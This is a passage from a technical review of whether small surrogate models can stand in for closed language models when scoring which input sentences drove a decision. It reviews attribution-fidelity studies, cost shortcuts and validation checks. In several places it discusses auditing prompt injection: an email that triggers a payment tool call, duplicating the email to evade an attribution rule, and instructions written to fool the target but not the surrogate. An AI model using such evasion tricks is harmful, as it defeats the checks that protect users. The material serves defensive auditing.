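They also found that open models agreed much more on the size of a change than on its alignment. They suggest this is because training pushes models towards similar representations in the directions that affect likely outputs, and constrains the other directions less. Scores can agree more closely than alignments, and did so in their data. One likely reason is that alignment counts every deletion equally. If a trivial deletion changes both representations by only 0.1, alignments of 0.3 and −0.3 disagree completely, but the scores, 0.06 and −0.06, differ little.

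The model's last step before z rescales the whole representation to a standard size. A deletion can change that scaling, and so change the log-odds, even if the change before rescaling was at right angles to v. In the open models that Chlenski and colleagues tested, this indirect effect was 6% to 16% as large as the direct one and worked against it about half the time.

### Further assumptions

The linear condition assumes that both models process the same text, but in practice the texts may differ. A provider may add instructions that the developer never receives, or hide the target's reasoning. Suppose the provider adds today's date and the target rejects a voucher because it has expired. Without today's date, the surrogate has no basis for treating the voucher as expired, so the line with the expiry date may score close to zero.

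The surrogate must also be able to do the task. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, and the target refuses a refund because the customer bought the item on 2 March and returned it on 5 April. A surrogate that can't work out the interval may favour refusal just as strongly when the purchase date is removed. The date then gets a low score even though the target's decision depended on it. The smallest model that Chlenski and colleagues tested, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, barely separated true statements from false ones and matched every other model poorly. Qwen models without instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to follow requests) also had log-odds near zero at every size, so an instruction-tuned surrogate is the safer choice for this kind of question.

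Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, use the surrogate only on inputs where it makes the same prediction as the target. They reason that different predictions suggest the models behave differently around that input. The check takes little compute, but two models can make the same prediction because of different spans. If an injected instruction misleads the target but not the surrogate, the check also discards the case that a developer trying to detect attacks most needs to examine.

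Keeping such a case raises another difficulty, because the surrogate may give the recorded output a very low probability. Suppose a surrogate trained to ignore instructions in emails gives the payment call a log-likelihood of −45 with the email and −46 without it. The email's score is 1, even if it would be 6 on the target. Teacher forcing can distort the score further. Once the software has supplied the opening of the call, the surrogate may give the rest a high probability, and the score then depends on how it continues a text it would hardly ever have started. A very low log-likelihood on the full input gives some warning of these problems, so a developer should check it before reading any scores.

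Deletion can leave unnatural text, which is a particular problem for transfer because the matrix A has to connect the two models on the shortened inputs too. Two models may behave alike on ordinary conversations but not on one with a missing request, because their training led them to handle broken input differently. The surrogate might respond more cautiously when the request is missing, while the target responds as before.

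Finally, the decision must still be open at the scored token. Written reasoning left in the input can settle it earlier, as in the payment example, and removing the span that led to that reasoning then has little effect. A model that reasons at length may settle its decision much earlier, possibly in text that the interface hides.

### Duplicated evidence

Leave-one-out scores can also mislead even when the surrogate matches the target perfectly. If a sentence appears twice in an input and either copy is enough for the decision, removing just one copy doesn't change the decision, so both copies can score low even though the decision depends on that sentence.

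| Input | Log-odds of the decision | Fall from the full input |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 5.0 | |
| Without the first copy | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Without the second copy | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Without either copy | −1.0 | 6.0 |

Each copy scores 0.1, although removing both causes a drop of 6 and reverses the decision. Shapley values handle this better because they average the drop from removing one copy when the other is present (0.1) and when it is absent (5.9). Each copy then scores 3.0, and the two scores add up to the full effect.

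Such repetition is common in model inputs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap, so treating them as independent is unrealistic. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that the same fact often appears in several places in long visual documents, and that hiding one region at a time conceals the model's dependence on that fact. An attacker can create the same situation by sending an email twice. If neither copy scores higher than the user's request, the rule of Kim and colleagues would let the payment through.

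Duplicates also undermine a shortcut for long inputs. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel first score whole paragraphs, keep the highest-scoring ones, and then score sentences within those. If two paragraphs contain the same decisive fact, both may score near zero and drop out before the second stage. Removing spans in pairs would reveal the dependence, but 20 spans form 190 pairs, and the test would still miss a fact that appears three times. Removing near-identical passages together takes less computation, if the developer can recognise them.

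Evidence can also be the absence of information. Chlenski and colleagues point out that the answer to a true/false question about a passage is often "false" because the passage does not say something. Deleting sentences cannot reveal this evidence because no sentence contains it.

### Do similar models have similar scores?

Outsiders can't compute A for a closed model, so the case for using a surrogate relies partly on general evidence that language models resemble one another. Liu, Yu and colleagues start from earlier findings that different models tend to behave alike on similar inputs, which they call homogeneity. They infer that a small model may respond to small input changes much as a large one does, though they say this is "not guaranteed for every instance".

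Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations inside different AI models are converging. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more similar. They hypothesize that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, a matrix like A becomes more plausible as models improve.

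Later work supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall similarity, compares the two models' patterns of similarity across a whole set of inputs. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report that correcting the measures for chance largely removes the growth of CKA with model size, but the overlap between local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs lie nearest to each other, still grows. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) also uses local measures, citing earlier work by Gröger and colleagues in which global measures gave the hypothesis only limited support.

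Local similarity matters here because a shortened input usually lies near the full one. A matrix that works only in that neighbourhood would be enough to rank the spans of a single input. But neighbourhood overlap measures only which inputs are close, and a score also depends on the direction from one to the other.

Even identical representations don't guarantee similar scores. Suppose that removing a sentence changes the representation from (3, 1) to (0, 1) in both models. If the answer direction is (2, 0) in the surrogate and (0, 2) in the target, the sentence scores 6 in the surrogate and 0 in the target. This example meets the first half of the linear condition but not the second.

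Something similar may happen in real models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before a model's internal state began to show whether its answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the later layers. The scores depend on the final representation, which comes at the end of those later layers, where the models differed most. Pairs of models also had slightly higher CKA on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered alike (0.906), and untrained models with random parameters were more similar by this measure than trained ones. Some of the apparent convergence may therefore come from the models' shared architecture.

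But low CKA doesn't rule out a good surrogate. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that simple two-layer networks with similar representations can compute different functions, and that those with different representations can compute the same function. The latter is possible because one can stretch or skew a network's internal representation with an invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer, leaving every output the same. CKA between the original and altered networks may be low, but the linear condition holds exactly, with c = 1, and all their leave-one-out scores are the same. Braun and colleagues also found that networks have much less of this freedom if they must withstand noise in their parameters, so trained models may vary less than the proof allows.

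## Small models as cheap stand-ins for large ones

The most direct test of a surrogate is to compare its scores with the target's own. Anyone with enough hardware can do this for a large open model by computing its scores exactly. Several research groups have tried small models as substitutes, mainly to save money, because exact scoring of a model with 70 billion parameters is slow. They compared the two sets of scores to measure how much accuracy they lost.

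### Four ways to cut the cost

AttriBoT combines four shortcuts, one of which is the surrogate. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel compare the shortcuts by counting arithmetic operations. A model with P parameters needs about 2PT operations to read T tokens, so the count grows with both model size and text length. For a document of 40 sentences in ten paragraphs of four, exact scoring runs the large model 40 times, on 39 sentences each time, so the model reads 1,560 sentences to explain one answer.

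The first shortcut is caching. A language model's computation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so removing sentence 30 doesn't change the results for sentences 1 to 29. The software stores those results and starts from sentence 31. This should halve the work in theory, but it made scoring only about 1.6 times as fast. The scores were unchanged apart from rounding errors.

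The second is hierarchical scoring, which scores whole paragraphs first and then the sentences within the best ones. In the example, scoring the paragraphs takes ten runs over 36 sentences each. Keeping the best two paragraphs leaves a document of eight sentences, and leaving out one sentence at a time takes eight runs over seven sentences each.

The third shortcut replaces the target with a smaller surrogate model, which scores the target's recorded response by teacher forcing. The number of runs stays the same, but each takes less compute, in proportion to the number of parameters. In the fourth, surrogate pruning, the surrogate scores every sentence and the target then rescores only the highest-scoring ones. This corrects the surrogate's errors where they matter most, but it requires the target to score a fixed string, which most closed models don't allow.

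The table applies the paper's formulas to the invented document. One unit of work is one sentence read by a 70-billion-parameter model. The counts leave out the question, the answer and any run with nothing removed.

| Method | Work for one answer | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scoring | 1,560 | 1 |
| Caching | 780 | 2 |
| Hierarchical scoring, keeping two paragraphs | 416 | 3.75 |
| Surrogate with 8 billion parameters | 178 | 8.75 |
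| Pruning with that surrogate, target rescores ten sentences | 268 | 5.8 |
| Surrogate with 1 billion parameters, caching and hierarchical scoring | 3 | about 525 |

The savings multiply because the shortcuts separately reduce the number of runs, the text read in each run and the size of the model. On real hardware, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured speed-ups of more than 300 times. At that speed, scoring an answer took about a thirtieth as long as generating it.

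The compute needed for scoring can also be reduced without a surrogate. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives each token a continuous weight, from fully included to fully deleted. Its algorithm uses a Taylor series to estimate the effect of deletion from how the output responds to small changes in the weights, then computes the few most uncertain scores exactly. This method doesn't depend on two models agreeing, but it requires access to the target's internals.

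### How closely the scores matched

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used two target models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. The surrogates were smaller models from the same families. Three were Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, and five were Qwen models with between half a billion and 32 billion. The researchers took about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a single Wikipedia article, HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles mixed with irrelevant paragraphs, and QASPER questions are about research papers on language processing. The average input had 1,249 tokens on HotpotQA and 4,116 on QASPER. The researchers shortened or left out the longest documents because exact scores would have taken too long to compute. An agent's history can be far longer than the inputs they used.

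On HotpotQA, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model's sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter target, and the one-billion-parameter model's had a correlation of 0.88. The squared correlations, which are used to measure attribution fidelity, are 0.88 and 0.77 respectively. Later work correctly quotes the 0.94, but that figure is for the largest of three surrogates, from the target's own family, on one question-answering dataset.

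Two models' scores can also be highly correlated when the models disagree about most sentences, if most scores are close to zero. Suppose one sentence out of 40 scores 10 in both models, and the other 39 have scores near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, that are unrelated between the models. The correlation is still about 0.97, although the models agree only about the one sentence. That may be enough to find the main cause of a decision, but not to tell whether a user's request or a tool result mattered more when their scores are close.

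For this reason, the more informative tests focus on the sources that stand out. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel identified the target's outliers, the sources with unusually high exact scores, and then checked where the surrogate ranked them. Their main measure is average precision, which is calculated by going down the surrogate's list, recording at each outlier the share of sources so far that are outliers, and averaging those shares. If there are two outliers and the surrogate ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

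Average precision fell as the surrogates got smaller, but small surrogates still did better than many methods that needed far more computation. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of random removals, needed orders of magnitude more computation to match AttriBoT's accuracy. The one exception was with the Qwen target, where adding up the model's attention weights worked surprisingly well, about ten points better than on Llama.

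The top half of a surrogate's list contained 90% of the target's outliers, and the top ten sources from the eight-billion-parameter Llama model contained 85%. A developer who uses a surrogate to shorten the list of sources would miss roughly one in ten to one in seven of the important ones. That is a modest loss for someone studying question answering, but in an investigation of an attack, the missing source could be the malicious one.

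Surrogates from a different family, such as a Mistral model standing in for Llama, also worked but were somewhat less accurate.

HotpotQA also comes with human annotations of the sentences needed for each answer. AttriBoT's average precision against these annotations fell by only 10% at a speed-up of 300 times. The shortcuts reduced agreement with the annotators less than agreement with the target, so some of the agreement between large and small models probably comes from the task. If one sentence contains the answer, almost any competent model will depend on it. The datasets provide less evidence about cases where the target relied on a sentence it should have ignored, which are the cases an auditor most wants to find.

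Results on agents also show that matching annotations is different from matching the target's own scores. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues compared surrogates' rankings with annotated sources of agents' actions. Leave-one-out scoring put the annotated source first for 45% of questions with a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, but for only 32% with a Granite model of the same size. In a separate test on open targets, surrogates that were better at reproducing the target's actions weren't consistently better at finding the annotated source. Some surrogates found it more reliably than the target itself did with the same method. The researchers take this as support for using surrogates, and it does support using them to find the right source. But a surrogate that matches annotations better than the target does must differ from the target's own scores.

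### Screening a surrogate before using it

Liu, Yu and colleagues extended the approach to closed models. Their targets were GPT-4o (the most expensive), GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and four larger open models. Their surrogates were Qwen and Llama models with eight billion parameters or fewer, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

The researchers explained the models' answers with LIME and Kernel SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model. Each explanation used 1,000 altered copies of the input, so explaining 50 inputs on GPT-4o takes 50,000 calls and costs over $100. Running the copies through a small model costs almost nothing, but the resulting explanation may be wrong for GPT-4o. They therefore check the small model once for the whole task and again for each input.

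The task-level check compares two explanations of the same answer, one made with the surrogate and one with the target. The measure is fidelity: how often the linear model in an explanation correctly predicts the target's answers to altered copies of the input. For each sampled input x, the check computes

d(x) = q_S(x) − 0.9 × q_T(x)

where q_S is the fidelity of the surrogate's explanation and q_T is that of the target's own. If the target's own explanation predicts 90% of its answers, the surrogate's must predict at least 81% for d to be zero or more.

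The software samples inputs on which the two models give the same answer. After each one, it uses a paired t-test to update a 95% confidence interval for the average of d. It accepts the surrogate once the whole interval is above zero. It rejects the surrogate once the whole interval is below zero, or if the interval still includes zero after 50 inputs.

Ordinary confidence intervals aren't designed for this kind of repeated checking, which gives a poor surrogate several chances to pass by luck. In these experiments, though, an average of 98.9% of the surrogates that passed did reach the 90% standard, and the lowest figure for any combination of task and method was 94.1%. The check accepted 76% to 80% of the adequate surrogates for LIME and 96% to 97% for Kernel SHAP. Wrongly rejecting a surrogate matters less than wrongly accepting one, because small models take little compute to run and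 a developer can test several.

The check requires explanations computed with the target model, so a test that ran to 50 inputs would cost as much as the $100 example. Most tests probably stop much earlier. For a set of 200 open-ended questions, the total cost of explaining GPT-4o with LIME was about the same as that of eight explanations computed with GPT-4o itself, counting local surrogates as free.

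Once a surrogate has passed the first check, the developer compares its prediction with the target's on each input, as described earlier. Where the two disagree, the developer uses the target instead, which takes the full amount of compute.

Fallback to the large model limits the savings. With GPT-4o as the target and surrogates at their commercial prices, the best surrogate made explanations 10.3 times cheaper for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but only 4.8 times cheaper for multiple-choice exam questions. Even with a free surrogate, the exam questions required 18% of the original spending on GPT-4o. The paper's headline saving of 90.5% matches the average over three tasks and two methods when local surrogates count as free. At commercial prices, the same average is 87%.

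The agreement check improves the explanations. With LIME and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen surrogate, average fidelity to GPT-4o on the exam questions was 75.3% over all inputs and 80.8% over those where the models agreed. GPT-4o's own explanations reached 88.0%, so the surrogate meets the standard of 90% of that figure on this task only with the check.

| Task | Fidelity of GPT-4o's own explanations | Fidelity of the Qwen surrogate's explanations | Surrogate as a share of GPT-4o |
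|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.7% | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| Exam questions | 88.0% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| Open-ended questions | 97.7% | 89.4% | 91.5% |

Fidelity varied widely between subjects. In high-school chemistry, the surrogate's fidelity was 58.6% before the agreement check and 73.4% after it. In world history, it was 82.7% before and 85.2% after. Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that models of different ability behave more alike on questions about a text than on calculations. They also expect small surrogates to match large models less well on tasks that require difficult reasoning.

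A developer who can't afford to query the target can compare several surrogates with one another. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues ran three small models and accepted the top-ranked source when all three agreed on it. When they disagreed, another language model chose among the leading candidates. This method found the annotated source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 57.3% for the best single surrogate. Even when the small models agree, they may share a weakness that the target doesn't have.

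### What fidelity measures

A fidelity above 90% of the target's own concerns predictions of the target's answers, which is a weaker test than agreement on which parts of the input mattered. In the invented example below, a question comes with two sentences of evidence, A and B. Both models answer "Yes" when the log-odds are above zero.

| Sentences in the input | Target: log-odds and answer | Surrogate: log-odds and answer |
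|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7, Yes | 7, Yes |
| Only A | 5, Yes | 1, Yes |
| Only B | 1, Yes | 5, Yes |
| Neither | −1, No | −1, No |

The surrogate always gives the same answer as the target, so an explanation that describes the surrogate perfectly would also have perfect fidelity to the target. But the leave-one-out scores are 6 for A and 2 for B in the target, and the reverse in the surrogate, so anyone relying on the surrogate would wrongly name B as the main cause.

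High fidelity is also easy to achieve when the answer rarely changes. If the target keeps its original answer for 85% of the altered copies, an explanation can reach 85% fidelity by giving every span a score of zero and always predicting that answer.

In the paper's results on world history questions, Kernel SHAP explanations made with GPT-4o predicted the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 76.3% of the time. Explanations made with that Qwen model itself predicted them 70.8% of the time, and the two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Since another model's explanations can predict a model's answers better than its own do, prediction accuracy can't be a straightforward test of whether two sets of span scores match. One likely reason for the gap is that Kernel SHAP chooses its weights to recover Shapley values, not to predict as many answers as possible.

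AttriBoT's test is stricter because it compares the two models' scores for each source. This matters because Chlenski and colleagues found that models with similar predictions can disagree sharply about which parts of the input caused those predictions.

### Editing prompts for GPT-4o

Liu, Yu and colleagues also used the surrogates' explanations to edit prompts and measured GPT-4o's performance. This test avoids the weakness in the fidelity measure, because a useless explanation leads to bad edits.

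The first experiment used prompts that begin with worked examples. Such examples improve answers but make every call more expensive, so the researchers deleted them, starting with the least important, for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. They tested eight sets of questions, covering school subjects, arithmetic and common sense, and repeated each test 15 times with different examples.

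With GPT-4o's own explanations, an average of 60% of the examples could be deleted, compared with 55% using the surrogates' explanations and 46% using random deletion. The paper reports that the surrogates reached 91.3% of the performance of GPT-4o's own explanations, averaged over the eight sets, but random deletion reaches about 75% by the same calculation. It is fairer to say that the surrogates achieved about two thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own explanations did.

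The small models' explanations did best on arithmetic problems and high-school psychology, where they achieved about 95% of what GPT-4o's explanations did. On chemistry they fell to 83%, which is consistent with the low fidelity in that subject.

In the second experiment, the researchers added harmful examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy dropped below 80%. They then deleted every example with a negative score.

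| Task | Accuracy after random deletion | After deletion guided by the surrogate | After deletion guided by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Completing a description (HellaSwag) | 88.4% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 79.6% | 90.7% | 91.5% |

Here the surrogate was nearly as useful as GPT-4o. This is the most encouraging result for security because the task was to find text that made a closed model behave badly, and the test measured whether the model recovered.

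This experiment is still some way from detecting an injected instruction. A misleading example probably harms most models in much the same way, so a surrogate can recognise it without closely resembling GPT-4o. But an attacker may write an instruction that works on the target and not on the surrogate. The experiment also used short tasks with known answers, while an agent's next action may take many acceptable forms.

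### Surrogates trained on the target's outputs

A developer could train a surrogate on the target's outputs instead of using an off-the-shelf model. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, using only the text that the target returns.

Their surrogate takes the sentences of a prompt and a response and produces a single number, called the energy, which is low when the two fit together. It doesn't generate text or compute the probability of a response. During training, the surrogate learns to give real pairs a lower energy than false ones. Some false pairs combine a prompt with a response by a human or a different language model, which teaches the surrogate the target's style. Others combine fragments of prompts and responses that don't belong together, which teaches it how particular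 sentences relate.

The researchers then train a second network, the interpreter, to choose the prompt sentences that led to a given response sentence. It learns to pick a small set that fits the response sentence well, while the sentences it leaves out fit badly. The system has about 181 million parameters, far fewer than even a small language model. The models it explains are GPT-4o mini and two open models, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and Gemma 2 with nine billion.

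Training the surrogate takes 20,000 calls to the target, after which explanations need none. LIME takes 1,000 calls per prompt in the same setting, so the trained surrogate uses fewer calls in total after 20 prompts. That threshold depends heavily on the choice of LIME as the comparison. A prompt in these experiments has about 15 sentences, so a leave-one-out test would take around 16 calls, and the trained surrogate would need 1,250 prompts to make up for its training calls. An off-the-shelf surrogate needs no calls to the target beyond the one that produced the decision.

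Rezaee and colleagues compared the interpreter's choices with exact leave-one-out scores on WikiBio, a task in which the target turns a list of facts into a short biography. The interpreter's first choice had the highest or second-highest exact score in 58% of cases, compared with 76% for LIME when it could use the target's log-likelihoods. The interpreter scored 0.63 on a measure of the whole ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, while a simple program that looked for similar wording in the facts and the biography scored 0.86. WikiBio suits that program because each sentence of a biography tends to repeat the words of the facts behind it, but the result shows that training an interpreter on a target's outputs doesn't guarantee a close match with the exact scores.

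The interpreter looked better when the researchers tested its choices on the target. They had the target write one new biography from the chosen sentences alone and another from the remaining sentences. A separate model judged how strongly each new biography supported the original sentence. A good choice gives high support in the first case and low support in the second. For the Llama target, the difference was 0.108 with the interpreter, 0.123 with exact leave-one-out scoring, 0.060 with word matching and −0.244 with random choices.

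When the researchers instead used the target's log-likelihood of the original sentence, the interpreter's difference was 0.124, compared with 0.725 for word matching. They prefer the first test because log-likelihood favors explanations that preserve exact wording. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to explain what a response means, but exact wording matters a lot in a tool call, where changing one digit of an account number sends a payment to a different account.

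The trained surrogate also learns mostly from which sentences occur together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe its explanations as observational, not causal. They offer an optional stage that sends shortened prompts to the target and trains the surrogate on the new responses, but this requires more calls to the target. Each surrogate is specific to a target and a kind of task. One trained on ordinary conversations would have seen few or no injected instructions and might handle them badly.

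A less drastic option is to adjust a general small model to the target with light fine-tuning. Liu, Yu and colleagues propose this for difficult reasoning tasks but have not yet tested it. The adjusted model could still score a recorded action by teacher forcing, which the energy-based surrogate can't do.

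## Comparing open models' scores with those of closed models

AttriBoT reports a close match between surrogate and target for large open models, whose exact scores anyone with enough hardware can compute. The tests on GPT-4o are less direct evidence because they covered predicted answers and edited prompts. *Surrogate Fidelity* compares the leave-one-out scores themselves, span by span, for closed models that still returned log-probabilities.

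Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, presented the study at a machine-learning workshop in 2026 and have since revised it heavily. In the workshop abstract, they reported that models that give the same answer often do so for different reasons, and called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for transferring an explanation. In the revision, they still find modest agreement between models' scores, but they explain the gap between predictions and scores differently and add a way to identify inputs where a surrogate is likely to be right.

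### Eleven models and 27,516 deletions

The researchers ran five models on their own hardware, four from Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and one from Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They reached six more through APIs that return the 19 most likely tokens. Three of these are closed (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). The other three are large Llama models, which the researchers treated as closed even though their weights are public. Half of the 30 "open-to-closed" pairs therefore have a hosted open model as the target.

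The main task was BoolQ, whose prompts each consist of instructions, a short passage and a true/false question. Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time from 3,270 prompts, which gave 27,516 shortened prompts. For each of the 55 model pairs, they computed prediction fidelity from the log-odds of "true" against "false" on the full prompts, and attribution fidelity from the leave-one-out scores of all the sentences together.

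The researchers repeated the measurements on three other tasks. In ANLI, the model decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In WinoGrande, it chooses which of two options fills a blank in a sentence, and in RACE, it answers reading-comprehension questions with four options. Because ANLI and RACE questions have more than two possible answers, they used the RV coefficient, which extends the squared correlation to several numbers at once. RV values tend to be higher than squared correlations, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the BoolQ values.

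| Task | Prediction fidelity, all pairs | Attribution fidelity, all pairs | Prediction fidelity, open to closed | Attribution fidelity, open to closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, single words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| ANLI, easiest round (RV) | 0.531 | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.239 |
| ANLI, hardest round (RV) | 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.475 | 0.223 |
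| RACE (RV) | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.751 | 0.314 |

These are medians over pairs. An attribution fidelity of 0.404 means that the best straight-line prediction of the closed model's scores from the open model's explains about 40% of their variance. The typical error of that prediction is still 77% of the error from guessing the average score every time. The ranking of sentences within a single prompt, which matters more to someone looking for a cause, also matched only moderately, with an average within-prompt rank correlation of 0.41 for the median pair.

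Attribution fidelity was slightly higher when both models came from the same family. On BoolQ, it was 0.489 within families and 0.439 across them, and the pattern was the same on most of the other tasks. Being closed made no visible difference in itself, since the median was 0.399 for pairs of open models and 0.404 for open-to-closed pairs.

Scores for single words matched much less well. Noise doesn't explain the drop, because the open models give identical results on every run and their agreement fell just as far, from 0.399 to 0.165. In the workshop version, the researchers traced most of the drop to the direction of the internal change, on which the open models hardly agreed at word level. Deleting one word often leaves a broken sentence with most of its meaning intact, and two models may well repair it differently. A developer who wants scores that carry over between models should score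 whole sentences or longer spans.

### A floor and a ceiling for agreement

Two models' scores can be correlated even if neither model responds to the sentences' content. When both models give the same answer, deleting the question makes both less confident, so their log-odds of "true" both fall if the answer was "true" and both rise if it was "false". The question's scores then have the same sign in both models, whatever the passage is about.

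To measure this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's scores among sentences and recomputed the squared correlation. They swapped scores only between sentences that had the same role and position in the prompt, and only across prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from the two models. Any remaining agreement could not depend on what the sentences said. The median after shuffling was 0.175, about 39% of the observed 0.451.

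Nearly all of the agreement that remained after shuffling came from the question. On passage sentences alone, agreement after shuffling was only 0.017, compared with an observed 0.404 over all pairs and 0.365 for open-to-closed pairs. The passage figures are therefore the better measure of whether two models use the same evidence. Every pair's observed agreement was higher than in any of its 100 shuffles, so surrogates carry some information about which sentences mattered to the target.

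In another check, using only the open models, the researchers replaced each model's answer direction with a random direction of the same length and measured how well the resulting scores agreed between models. The squared correlation was about 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the real answer direction, so roughly a quarter of the agreement between open models would appear with almost any direction.

The ceiling on attribution fidelity is below 1 because hosted models don't return exactly the same probabilities each time. The researchers ran the whole BoolQ experiment five more times. Between runs, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.953 and GPT-4.1's at 0.958. If the noise in the two models is independent, the squared correlation between their scores can be at most 0.913, the product of those two numbers. Every other pair has a higher ceiling. Dividing each pair's attribution fidelity by its ceiling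 raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement.

The repeat runs also showed that a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all five repeats, but these correlated at only 0.925 with its results from about two months earlier. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.891. A developer who validates a surrogate against a hosted model would need to repeat the test from time to time.

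### Why predictions seemed to match better than scores

The workshop version's main finding was that prediction fidelity greatly overstates attribution fidelity. On BoolQ, prediction fidelity was higher in all 55 pairs. According to the revision, most of this gap comes from the mix of true and false answers in the data.

The mix raises prediction fidelity. Suppose, for example, that two models answer six questions, three with the answer "true" and three with the answer "false".

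| Correct answer | Surrogate's log-odds | Target's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| True | 5, 6, 7 | 10, 13, 10 |
| False | −5, −6, −7 | −10, −13, −10 |

Over all six questions, the squared correlation is 0.97. Within either row it is zero, because the surrogate's confidence does not predict the target's. The overall figure is high only because both models separate the true statements from the false ones.

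This effect has much less influence on leave-one-out scores. Each score is the difference between two readings of the same prompt, so anything the correct answer adds to both readings cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues recomputed both figures on subsets of the BoolQ questions.

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs in which prediction fidelity is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
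| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models right | 0.883 | 0.586 | 55 of 55 |
| Both models right, answer is "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models right, answer is "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

Within one answer, the gap shrinks or disappears. When both models are also right, it reverses, and the models are much more alike in which sentences mattered than in how confident they are. This is plausible, since the same sentence can be decisive for two models even if their probabilities differ in how extreme they are. The question probably accounts for some of the 0.559 and 0.508, though, because these figures include every part of the prompt.

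The original warning still holds in practice, because an overall prediction fidelity of 0.7 doesn't mean that the scores match equally well. But the two numbers measure different things on different scales, so comparing them is no longer good evidence that models reach the same answers for different reasons.

Prediction fidelity may still help in choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94, so the pairs that agreed most on answers nearly always agreed most on scores. The smallest Qwen model probably accounts for part of the high correlation, because it is in ten of the pairs and agrees poorly with every other model on both measures.

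This doesn't contradict the agent results of Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues. They found that imitating the target more closely didn't reliably improve a surrogate's rankings, but they compared those rankings with annotated sources, not with the target's own scores. Similar behaviour may be a good sign that a surrogate's scores resemble the target's, but it may not reliably show whether either model's scores point to the correct source.

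### Missing log-probabilities

An API that returns only 19 tokens can leave out every form of "true" or every form of "false" when the model is nearly certain of the other answer. Across the hosted models, 0.2% to 9.4% of the answer scores were missing on BoolQ, 9% to 24% on WinoGrande, and 14% to 51% on ANLI.

For BoolQ and WinoGrande, Chlenski and colleagues left out any sentence with a missing reading. When they instead filled the gaps with a value just beyond the most extreme one they had observed for that model, attribution fidelity fell from 0.404 to 0.165 for open-to-closed pairs and from 0.521 to 0.133 for pairs of hosted models. Pairs of open models have no gaps, so their figure stayed at 0.399.

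The filled-in values cause this drop because they give every affected sentence an extreme score, whatever its real effect. With GPT-4.1, 15% of the sentences received a score of 59 or −59, while 99% of the measurable scores were below 42 in absolute value. A deletion that actually changed the log-odds by 2 could therefore appear to be the most important in the dataset. These artificial scores accounted for 81% of the variance in GPT-4.1's data and 70% in GPT-4o's.

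Leaving out sentences with missing scores is clearly better, but the results then cover fewer sentences. The median open-to-closed pair keeps 95% of the sentences, while the median pair that includes GPT-4.1 keeps only 75%. The hosted model was most certain of its answer on the sentences that are left out. An agent may be just as certain when it makes a tool call, and the study has the least evidence about decisions made with that much certainty.

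For ANLI and RACE, the researchers filled in missing log-probabilities with a value slightly below the lowest one they had seen. That choice affects the absolute figures but not the order of the measures. The low open-to-closed figures on ANLI may be partly due to the filled-in values.

### Changing the instructions

Besides deleting sentences to test how much a model depends on them, Chlenski and colleagues tested the effect of replacing the system prompt. They used a program that improves prompts automatically to write ten alternative instructions for ANLI, gave each to all eleven models on 400 questions from its hardest round, and recorded how each model's log-odds changed.

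The new instructions made the models' answers more similar, raising the mean squared correlation between two models' log-odds from 0.385 to 0.480. But the changes in log-odds were only weakly correlated between models. Their mean squared correlation was 0.092, lower than the median of 0.145 for sentence deletions on the same task. The contrast was greatest for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had a squared correlation of 0.840 for their log-odds under the new instructions but only 0.095 for the changes.

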